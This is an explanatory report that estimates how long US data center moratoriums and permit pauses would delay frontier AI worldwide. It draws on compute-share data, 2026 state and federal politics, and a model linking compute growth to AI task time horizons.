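# How much would a US data center slowdown delay frontier AI worldwide?

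## What is being asked, and how much AI computing power does the US hold?

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds thousands of specialized chips, along with the power supply and cooling they need. Companies use data centers to develop AI systems and run them for customers. About 70% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, where opposition to new data centers became a national political force in 2026. If that opposition caused a lasting cut in construction, AI companies would have less computing power than they had planned, and the most capable AI systems would probably arrive later. Some evidence points to a delay of weeks, and some to more than a year.

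This report estimates how many months a US data center slowdown would set back frontier AI worldwide, as measured at a given date. "Frontier" means the most capable AI systems that exist anywhere at a given time, including those a company has built but not released. If a slowdown only moved the leading systems from Texas to Abu Dhabi, with no time lost, the delay would be zero.

### What computing power does

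"Compute" is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Much of what the public knows about the world's stock of compute comes from Epoch AI's estimates.

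A training run feeds a model a vast quantity of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Before a large run, researchers test ideas in many smaller ones, and the compute they use for these tests is called experimental compute. Running the finished model to answer users also takes compute, and this is called inference. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer short of compute can protect its research by serving fewer users, but it then gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips.

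Chips differ widely in computing power, so analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the compute of a single Nvidia H100, the chip that led the 2023 surge in AI capacity, so a chip with three times the H100's rating counts as three. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many low-precision (8-bit) operations a chip can perform per second, and cautions that real performance depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world total of about 20 million.

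### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but lower by compute because Chinese companies depend more on less powerful chips. Epoch AI combined estimates of China's domestic production with customs records, which can be used to trace nearly all advanced AI chips because they go through Taiwan for packaging, a late manufacturing step. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the US share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

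A different method gives a similar answer for the US. Epoch AI also keeps a list of known AI clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together. As of May 2025, it placed about three quarters of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* tabulates the same kind of data through July 2025, and its figures work out to 69% for the US and 18% for China. The American lead is recent, since each country had about 40% in those tables in January 2020. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster list, estimates that the list captures only 10 to 20% of existing capacity, and the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound. The customs-based numbers deserve more weight because they cover far more of the market.

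Epoch AI estimates that the five American "hyperscalers" that run the largest data center fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. These shares are based on who owns the compute, regardless of where it is located.

| What the estimate measures | United States | China | Period |
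|---|---|---|---|
| Location, from customs records and Chinese production | 72% | about 10% | since 2022 |
| Location, from known clusters | about 75% | 15% | May 2025 |
| Ownership | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% | end of 2025 |

The 72% and 71% figures nearly match only by coincidence. The ownership figure leaves out American companies beyond the big five, such as the cloud provider CoreWeave and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and includes chips that the five keep in other countries. For China, the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates these at about 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China. Adding it to the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned openly brings China to between 8 and 9% of a 20-million world total, which closes most of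 the gap between 5% and 10%.

The company that uses a chip is often not the one that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from cloud providers. Competitors also rent to one another. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. The five leading developers, all American or part of American companies, together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, under a third of the world total. Chinese companies also rent chips in third countries, which US export rules generally allowed when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026. A count by location lists those chips under the host country, and a count by owner lists them under the cloud company, so neither includes them in China's total.

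Estimating the effect of a US slowdown starts with the share of AI computing power located in the US, because a county board or state legislature can block a local data center but has no authority over chips in Malaysia. Ownership and use matter at later steps. Owners decide whether to send chips abroad when they can't install them at home, and the split among users determines how much a shortage affects the companies building frontier models.

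### How fast the total grows

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that additions, meaning the compute newly installed in a year, were 2.7 times those of 2024. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Growth in 2023 was roughly sixfold, which helps explain why an earlier Epoch AI estimate, by Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, showed the total stock growing faster, at 3.3-fold per year since 2022. There are hints of a further slowdown in the recent data, but they are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that buyers may have been between chip generations.

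The 2.5 figure is based on sales, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that delivered chips can take additional time to come online in data centers. The figure also depends on the unit used. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A slowdown would cause the largest loss in whatever grows fastest, so a lag calculated from 8-bit operations could understate the loss for companies that mainly need to run agents.

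At this growth rate, most of the stock is less than a year old. If each year's additions are 2.5 times the previous year's, the stock equals the latest year's additions multiplied by 1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² and so on, which sums to 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. The latest year's additions are therefore 60% of the total (ignoring chips that owners have retired), so a cut in construction would noticeably affect the total within a year or two even if every existing data center kept running.

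### From a blocked site to a later model

A blocked US data center can affect frontier AI only by reducing the compute available to its developers. With fewer US sites, some chips have nowhere to run in the country. Owners install some of them abroad, and the rest go unused or never leave the factory, so world compute falls below plan. Frontier developers then have less compute than they expected, though their shortfall may be smaller or larger than the world's. They train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer users, and a given level of capability arrives later. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long skilled humans need for them.

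OpenAI's growth suggests that compute growth depends heavily on building data centers. According to Epoch AI, the company's data center power rose roughly tenfold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while its compute rose about 17-fold. Better chips account for the difference, but most of the growth came from more power, which requires more data center capacity.

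The early part of the chain fits in one formula:

**share of world additions lost = US share × cut × (1 − leakage)**

The US share is the fraction of the world's new compute that would have gone to the United States. The cut is the fraction by which US additions fall below plan. Leakage is the fraction of the blocked compute that companies install in another country instead. With a US share of 72%, a cut of 50% and leakage of 50%, the loss is 0.72 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.18, so the world installs 18% less new compute than it would have. With no leakage the loss would be 36%, and with complete leakage it would be zero.

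Cuts here are measured against planned US additions, which rise steeply. If additions were on course to grow 2.5-fold a year, the US could build half of what it planned for the next year and still install 25% more than the year before. Freezing additions at the current level would be a deeper cut, leaving them 60% below plan after one year and 84% below after two. The estimates use three reference cuts, which put US additions 6% (mild), 50% (half) or 100% (full) below plan. If half of the lost US additions were built abroad instead (50% leakage), the mild cut would remove about 2% of world additions and the full cut 36%.

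### Why a 72% share does not mean a 72% slowdown

The US has 72% of the compute, but stopping all US construction would slow AI by less than 72%, even with no leakage. The chips already installed would keep working, and the remaining 28% of additions would keep arriving. The world's total compute would also fall behind plan gradually. In the 18% example, it would be about 11% below plan after one year and 15% after two, since older chips make up less and less of the total.

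A policy that cuts world compute additions by the same fraction every year causes a constant delay, provided additions keep growing at the same rate. If the fraction grows each year, so does the delay. For example, if additions run 18% below plan every year but still grow 2.5-fold annually, they reach each level a little over two and a half months late. If the whole 72% were lost and the remaining additions grew at the usual rate, the delay would be about 17 months. These are delays in compute, and they don't account for how developers respond or how closely capability follows compute.

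Several adjustments could make the real delay shorter. Because the five leading developers use under a third of the world's AI compute, they could outbid other users for what remains, and the loss would fall largely on companies far from the frontier. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, would continue during a slowdown. The US share may also fall from 72%. In a Federal Reserve tabulation of projects on record in mid-2025, the US share of planned cluster capacity outside China falls from 87% at the end of 2026 to 54% in 2030. That forecast is weak, since the 2030 total includes some projects with no announced date and many announced projects are never built, but a falling share would shrink the effect of any given cut. If chips are scarcer than places to run them, some blocked sites would have stood partly empty anyway.

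Other adjustments push the delay up. The most recent US share, 78%, is above the average since 2022, and using it in the example raises the loss from 18% to 19.5%. Leakage takes time, because a company can't move a project to a country where the power and buildings aren't ready, so it might be much less than 50% in the early years of a slowdown. The delay also depends on which sites are blocked. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centers, operating or under construction in July 2026, account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Opposition that mainly blocked the largest sites could remove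 a modest share of world compute and still take away the sites that frontier training needs most.

The adjustment with the widest range is the software feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. If the loop is strong, less compute this year means weaker AI systems for doing research next year, and a lag that began at a few months could keep growing. The loop could also help developers find methods that need less compute, which would offset part of the loss.

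## How large could a US slowdown be?

American voters and officials decide only one term in the formula for lost compute, the size of the cut. In 2026 they considered measures ranging from town-level pauses to a federal ban on all new data center construction. These measures look severe as written, but by the fall they had delayed very few projects, so a plausible cut could range from a few percent of planned additions to all of them.

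### What a national moratorium would stop

The most sweeping proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it on March 25, 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

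Under the Senate bill, a site of any size is an AI data center if someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it has more than 20 megawatts of power capacity and either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. This second test would cover buildings designed for AI chips before anyone installed the chips. Twenty megawatts is about 1% of the data center power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

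The ban covers "construction or upgrading", which "may not commence or proceed". Because of the word "proceed", builders would have to stop work on half-finished campuses, and the bill makes no exception for projects that already have permits. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but its definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones in an existing building could count as an upgrade. Existing data centers could keep running, but if they couldn't replace their chips, US compute would stay roughly where it was on the day the law took effect.

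The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that require federal review of AI products before release, spread AI's economic gains to workers, prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and give communities the power to reject projects. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

A separate section would require the Commerce Department, from the day of enactment, to prohibit exports of chips, and of products containing them, for use in AI data centers in any country without laws comparable to those that would lift the moratorium. Probably few countries, if any, would qualify at first. The section is meant to prevent leakage, because a moratorium alone would push American companies to build in other countries.

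The ban could also block chips that were never going to the United States. Much of the 28% of new compute that goes to other countries consists of American-designed chips. If the ban blocked those too, world additions would fall by more than the 72% US share, and the chips China makes for itself would be a large part of what remained. The bill covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as direct exports, but its effect would depend heavily on whether the Commerce Department could enforce the ban on chips that leave Taiwan and never enter the United States.

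### The bill's chances

In early July, a data center moratorium had little support in Congress. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that it was "not on the table" as a House committee prepared to vote on data center energy legislation. Then Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 midterms. The lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose their seats, according to an analysis cited in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). Two weeks after the election, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (News From The States, 2026). The idea also had some Republican support. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his party to act before it lost its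 Senate majority, and his plans included a moratorium, according to *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (Newsweek, 2026).

The legislation that is moving through Congress would make AI companies pay for the power and grid improvements their sites need, and would also speed up federal approvals for energy and infrastructure projects. These provisions are part of a broad infrastructure bill that the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance on November 9 (Greenwood 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The bill would raise the cost of building data centers but might let companies build them sooner. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability from the industry is not the same as one prepared to halt construction nationally.

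A national halt before 2029 looks unlikely unless many more Republicans follow Hawley. President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, said he would have signed a Senate bill requiring tech companies to pay for their own power infrastructure, but nothing suggests he would sign a moratorium. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Sponsors of the moratorium bills will also have to reintroduce them when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

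### States, towns and governors

States can act sooner. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium, a one-year pause on new "hyperscale" (very large) data centers. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that people in the industry worried mainly that other Democrats would copy it. Maine's legislature also passed a pause, but the governor vetoed it. The direct effect of Maine's pause would have been tiny, because it involved less than 5 megawatts of capacity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarized in Chinese in Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026).

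Texas matters far more, because about a quarter of the planned US AI buildout is there, according to a CNN figure quoted in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection. On September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data center projects. Some construction permits still cleared through an automated filing system until advocacy groups noticed, and the agency then suspended 17 approvals. The freeze lasted less than two months. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

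Hinojosa has promised her own moratorium on new permits, to last until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and can replace Abbott's directives that day. Laws passed in the spring session generally take effect on September 1, so a freeze from her first day until then would last a little over seven months. Developers have about nine weeks before she takes office to obtain permits under Abbott. Hinojosa has tried to reassure businesses since the election, so a negotiated deal is possible. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's late rush of permits made an early deal less likely, because Democrats would press her to take a firm line.

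Other states may follow. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governor's race after campaigning for a statewide pause. Oregon has stopped issuing certain air and water permits for data centers until July 2027. On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and in 40 of them they favored restrictions or sided against development. Their concerns included electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

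### Measured delays so far

A tracker run by the newsletter Interconnected showed 55 active local data center moratoriums in April and 183 in August (*Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*). By October there were more than 300, but they were likely to delay only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware (*300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*).

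That finding comes from Maya Barkin of SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual data center projects and sells its forecasts to subscribers. Barkin checked about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with moratoriums, project by project. Most projects already had legal protection or didn't need the affected approval until after the pause expired. Her count of delayed capacity had risen from 1.5 gigawatts in September, and neither count includes the Texas permit freeze.

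Tom's Hardware compares the 2.3 gigawatts delayed by local bans with the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027. It doesn't say what area the 38 gigawatts cover, but it is probably the United States. A later article, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), puts 2027 additions at 33.8 gigawatts in the top 20 states alone and more than 50 gigawatts worldwide, and the US total should fall between the two. If so, local bans were delaying the equivalent of 6% of one year's US additions. The ratio is rough because some of the 2.3 gigawatts may not have been due in 2027.

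### Why new limits would bite from 2028

A permit freeze stops projects that still need a permit, and most of the capacity due in 2027 is past that stage. Barkin and colleagues estimate that builders have already started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) describes 40 campuses due in 2027, totaling more than 24 gigawatts. Most are more than half finished, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. Between January and mid-October 2026, companies also signed just under $1 trillion in data center leases they can't cancel, which gives them a strong reason to see the buildings finished.

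SemiAnalysis expects the US to add 62.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2028, close to 30% of it in Texas. Builders haven't started on most of the 62.2 gigawatts. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues looked at the governor's races in the states with the most planned capacity. Nine of the 20 major-party nominees wanted a pause on new construction, and the other 11 wanted only conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades or studying water use. A developer can meet a condition by spending money, but can't proceed when a state stops issuing an approval it needs.

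If a candidate who favored a pause had won in every state that had one, those states would have held roughly 30 gigawatts of the data center capacity planned for 2028, or 48% of the national total. If the milder candidate had won in each state, the states with winners who favored a pause would have held 5.7 gigawatts, mostly in Ohio and Oregon, where both nominees supported a pause.

The actual results were close to the first case. Hinojosa's win puts about 18 gigawatts of capacity in Texas under a governor who campaigned for a pause. Adding the 5.7 gigawatts brings the total to about 24, before counting Georgia. Much less than that would be late, because a seven-month pause doesn't delay a project that gets its permits before January or doesn't need them until October.

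Estimates published since the election show that far more capacity can be exposed to a slowdown than is delayed by it. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that Orennia, an energy analytics firm, found new risk to 191 gigawatts of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is three times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028, and many projects on such lists would never be built, whoever was governor. In Texas, for example, SemiAnalysis judged that about 311 of the more than 410 gigawatts of grid requests would not become real capacity.

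Morgan Stanley expects about 5 gigawatts of US capacity to open a year late, in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026), published after AI shares had fallen on fears of a construction slowdown. That is 8% of the 2028 additions SemiAnalysis forecasts, slightly more than the 6% from local bans. The bank's estimate is the better guide to what the election has done so far, but it could prove too low if Hinojosa's pause lasts beyond the spring session or if Georgia and Ohio adopt long pauses.

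### Delays that have nothing to do with the law

Data centers also run late for ordinary reasons, and in the totals these delays can look like the effect of political resistance. In the spring of 2026, a claim spread that half of the US capacity planned for the year would be late or canceled. The claim came from the research firm Sightline, which counted only 5 of 12 planned gigawatts as under construction. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) disputed it. According to Huxiu, SemiAnalysis used satellite images to find that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity the largest cloud companies would have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only 1% over six months.

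Some ordinary delays are long. Batteries, transformers and circuit breakers make up less than 10% of the cost of a data center, but one late part can hold up the whole project, as an executive at the developer Crusoe explains in Futurism's *Cancel Culture*. A campus in New Jersey that was supposed to take four months took ten. Ontiveros and colleagues are very optimistic about 2027, but they acknowledge that workers don't show up, suppliers deliver late and developers struggle to raise money. The investor Brad Gerstner was less optimistic than they were. He guessed that only about 25 gigawatts would be built worldwide in 2027, when SemiAnalysis was forecasting 43.

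The dispute affects how to measure a cut. SemiAnalysis says its forecast already allows for ordinary delays, so a shortfall against it is a fair measure of what new restrictions do. Measuring against developers' own announcements would wrongly count ordinary delays, such as late transformers, as effects of the restrictions. Ordinary delays and delays from restrictions also overlap. If a project is already waiting a year for electrical equipment, a seven-month permit freeze may not delay it any further.

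In other cases the law causes the power shortage. Many developers plan to generate their own electricity because the grid can't supply them in time, and a gas plant needs an air permit. The Texas freeze covered those permits. According to Mesa, one of the first approvals after the freeze ended was for a 750-megawatt gas plant to supply a SpaceX data center.

### Three reference cuts

Each of the three reference cuts lasts for years. The cuts are measured against planned additions, meaning a forecast like SemiAnalysis's that already accounts for ordinary delays.

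The mild cut of 6% is the measured effect of local bans in October 2026. Morgan Stanley's estimate after the election is only slightly larger, so the mild cut is roughly the slowdown the United States already has.

The 50% cut is about what would happen if every state where a candidate for governor campaigned for a pause adopted a long one, and almost all of the roughly 30 gigawatts failed to open on time. That would take much more than Hinojosa has promised. Several large states would have to stop issuing permits and keep renewing the pause, and developers would have to fail to move their projects to states without one. Even then, the US would add about 31 gigawatts in 2028, somewhat less than in 2027.

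The 100% cut corresponds to the Moratorium Act. It is the only one of the three that would also stop sites already under construction, so it would take effect in 2027 instead of 2028.

| Reference cut | Loss from the 62.2 GW planned for 2028 | World additions lost if nothing moves abroad | Closest real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (6%) | about 4 GW | 4% | Local bans as of October 2026 |
| Half (50%) | about 31 GW | 36% | Long pauses in every state where a nominee for governor backed one |
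| Full (100%) | all of it | 72%, or more with the export ban | The Moratorium Act |

In the table, compute falls in proportion to lost power. The real loss would be somewhat smaller if owners put their newest and most efficient chips in the sites they could still open.

A bigger caveat is that every restriction adopted so far is temporary. If 5 gigawatts open in 2029 instead of 2028, and nothing else slips, the US catches up by the end of 2029. For the mild cut to last, states or localities would have to block a similar share of projects every year, which would mean more gigawatts each time because planned additions are growing so quickly.

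## How closely does frontier progress follow growth in computing power?

How much a compute shortage delays frontier AI depends on how strongly capability responds to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most direct estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They conclude that capability growth is proportional to compute growth, so if compute grew half as fast, capability would too. Their reasoning is simple, but it assumes steady growth, and capability has grown much faster since 2024.

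### How researchers measure capability

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR hires skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

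OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR compares a two-hour horizon to what a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours.

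From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any AI model doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) rechecked this with a larger set of tasks and got the same doubling time of 196 days. At that pace, the horizon grows three- to fourfold a year.

### Why the growth rates would be proportional

The argument starts with a formula for capability:

**time horizon = F(A × C)**

C is the compute used to train an AI model, and A measures how good the training methods are. If researchers find a method that gets the same result from half the compute, A doubles, which helps as much as doubling C. F is the function that converts the product of A and C into a time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues assume almost nothing about the shape of F at this stage.

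The key quantity is the elasticity of capability to compute, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. Since A and C have the same effect, the growth rate of the time horizon equals this elasticity times the sum of the growth rates of A and C.

A second formula describes how methods improve:

**growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β**

E is experimental compute, and more of it speeds up algorithmic progress. A appears in the denominator because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The positive numbers λ and β set the strength of each effect. Economists have used the same formula to describe research in general since the 1990s.

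Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. Progress slows if methods improve so quickly that the denominator outgrows the numerator, and speeds up if the numerator grows faster. Growth in A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. Whitfill and colleagues find that, if compute keeps growing at its recent rate, half of any gap between A's growth rate and this one closes within months.

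They also assume that developers split their research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in a constant ratio, so that both grow at the same rate as the total. Putting the pieces together gives the main result:

**growth of time horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute**

If the elasticity and λ/β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The formula for algorithmic progress already treats λ and β as constants. Whitfill and colleagues base their assumption of a constant elasticity on past trends. Time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at steady rates through 2025, which is possible in this formula only if the elasticity was also constant. A constant elasticity means F is a power law, so each doubling of A × C multiplies the time horizon by the same factor.

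"Half the growth" here means half the compound growth rate. If compute triples every year, halving that rate leaves it growing about 1.7-fold a year. A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every 14 months.

The reference cuts delay compute by a fixed number of months instead of lowering its growth rate. With fewer experiments, developers also find each new method that many months late, so capability ends up lagging by the same amount as compute. This doesn't depend on the shape of F. Slower compute growth is worse because the lag keeps widening.

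The formulas leave out any contribution from AI systems that do research themselves, because compute for experiments is the only input to better methods.

### A test on Llama and Qwen

If the elasticity is constant, AI models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when their horizons are plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Families trained with different methods should have lines with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this using two families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

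The 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of training compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). However, the line flattened among the largest models, which could mean that extra compute yields smaller and smaller gains.

Some of the flattening may have come from Meta training all the Llama models on the same body of text, which left the larger ones with less text relative to their size than would have been ideal. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much compute each model would have needed to reach the same training result with the ideal balance of size and data. This adjustment raised the shared-slope R² to 0.949.

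The estimated elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute would multiply the time horizon by about 2.8. Doubling the horizon with compute alone would take 4.6 times as much. The full effect of more R&D compute is nearly twice as large, because it also allows more experiments that improve methods. If λ/β is 0.95, as estimated, the combined elasticity is 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.89. Compute and time horizons should therefore grow at nearly the same rate, as they did at OpenAI.

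The test supports the theory only modestly, because it covers just two families and other theories with a constant elasticity would pass it too. The elasticity is also imprecise. Whitfill and colleagues use it to calculate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 each year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 37.

### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

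Whitfill and colleagues then used the formula to forecast what would happen if OpenAI followed its spending plans. They estimated the company's past R&D compute from tax filings and Epoch AI data, guessing which chips it had used and what it had paid. They took spending through 2030 from OpenAI projections reported in the press in 2025 and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate afterward. On this path, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows.

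AI with a one-month time horizon (about 170 working hours) at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the old trend implies.

Harder milestones are delayed more because developers have to make more of the progress after growth has slowed. If progress slowed to half its speed at the start of 2028, a milestone due in 2027 would still arrive on time, one due at the start of 2029 would arrive a year late, and one due at the start of 2030 would arrive two years late. An AI model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon reaches any given length later, and more of the progress toward that length happens in the slow period.

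Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which the elasticity falls as compute grows, as the flattening among the larger models suggests. It fit the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. In this version, the slowdown delays a one-week time horizon by seven years, compared with two in the main version, because each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last. The main forecast understates the delay if the elasticity falls over time and overstates it if the elasticity rises.

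### Adding human researchers

A shortage of data centers wouldn't stop AI companies from hiring, so Whitfill and colleagues also considered a version in which better methods come from both experimental compute and human researchers. Researchers get about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third, following an estimate for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving the growth of compute slows capability growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

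The 45% figure implies that compute grows at least sixfold a year, which is faster than recent growth. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. With compute tripling each year, the calculation has three steps, using natural logarithms for growth rates:

- Compute grows at 1.10 a year. It counts once through training and another 0.31 times through experiments (0.95 × 0.33), so it contributes 1.31 × 1.10 = 1.44.
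- Staff grow at 0.47 a year and count 0.64 times (0.95 × 0.67), so they contribute 0.30.
- Halving the growth of compute removes 0.72 from a total of 1.74, which is 41%.

The loss is 43% with fourfold growth and 40% with the chip market's 2.5-fold growth. Researchers have a large weight in finding new methods, but they matter little here because their numbers grow much more slowly than compute and training depends on compute alone.

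By the same figures, if compute ran ten months late while hiring went ahead as planned, capability would eventually run a little over eight months late. The lag would be shorter at first because it would take time for the missing experiments to result in worse methods. If a chip shortage also made companies hire fewer researchers, capability would lag by nearly as much as compute. Whitfill and colleagues think hiring could plausibly fall in this way, since the same investors pay for chips and researchers.

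The fixed split between training and experiments is harder to defend. Whitfill and colleagues show that changing the split would make little difference if training and experiments got compute in proportion to their returns. With λ/β at 0.95, their shares would have to be about equal. But in the version with falling elasticity, they assume that training uses only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. Taken literally, their formulas imply that doubling this to a fifth would gain a developer three to five months of progress. Developers could do that today, so if they don't, experiments are probably worth more than the formulas suggest. Losing experimental compute may therefore slow progress more than the estimates above imply.

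### Time horizons have sped up, but chip sales haven't

The derivation depends on time horizons and compute both growing at constant rates. That was a fair description of the data through early 2025, but time horizons have grown much faster since then.

| Period | Doubling time of the longest horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
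| 2025, through August | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Latest, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). METR published its latest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

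Forecasters who knew the data well didn't expect this. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40 hours. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long-run trend alone implied a little under 20 hours. Within two months, she thought her forecast was much too low.

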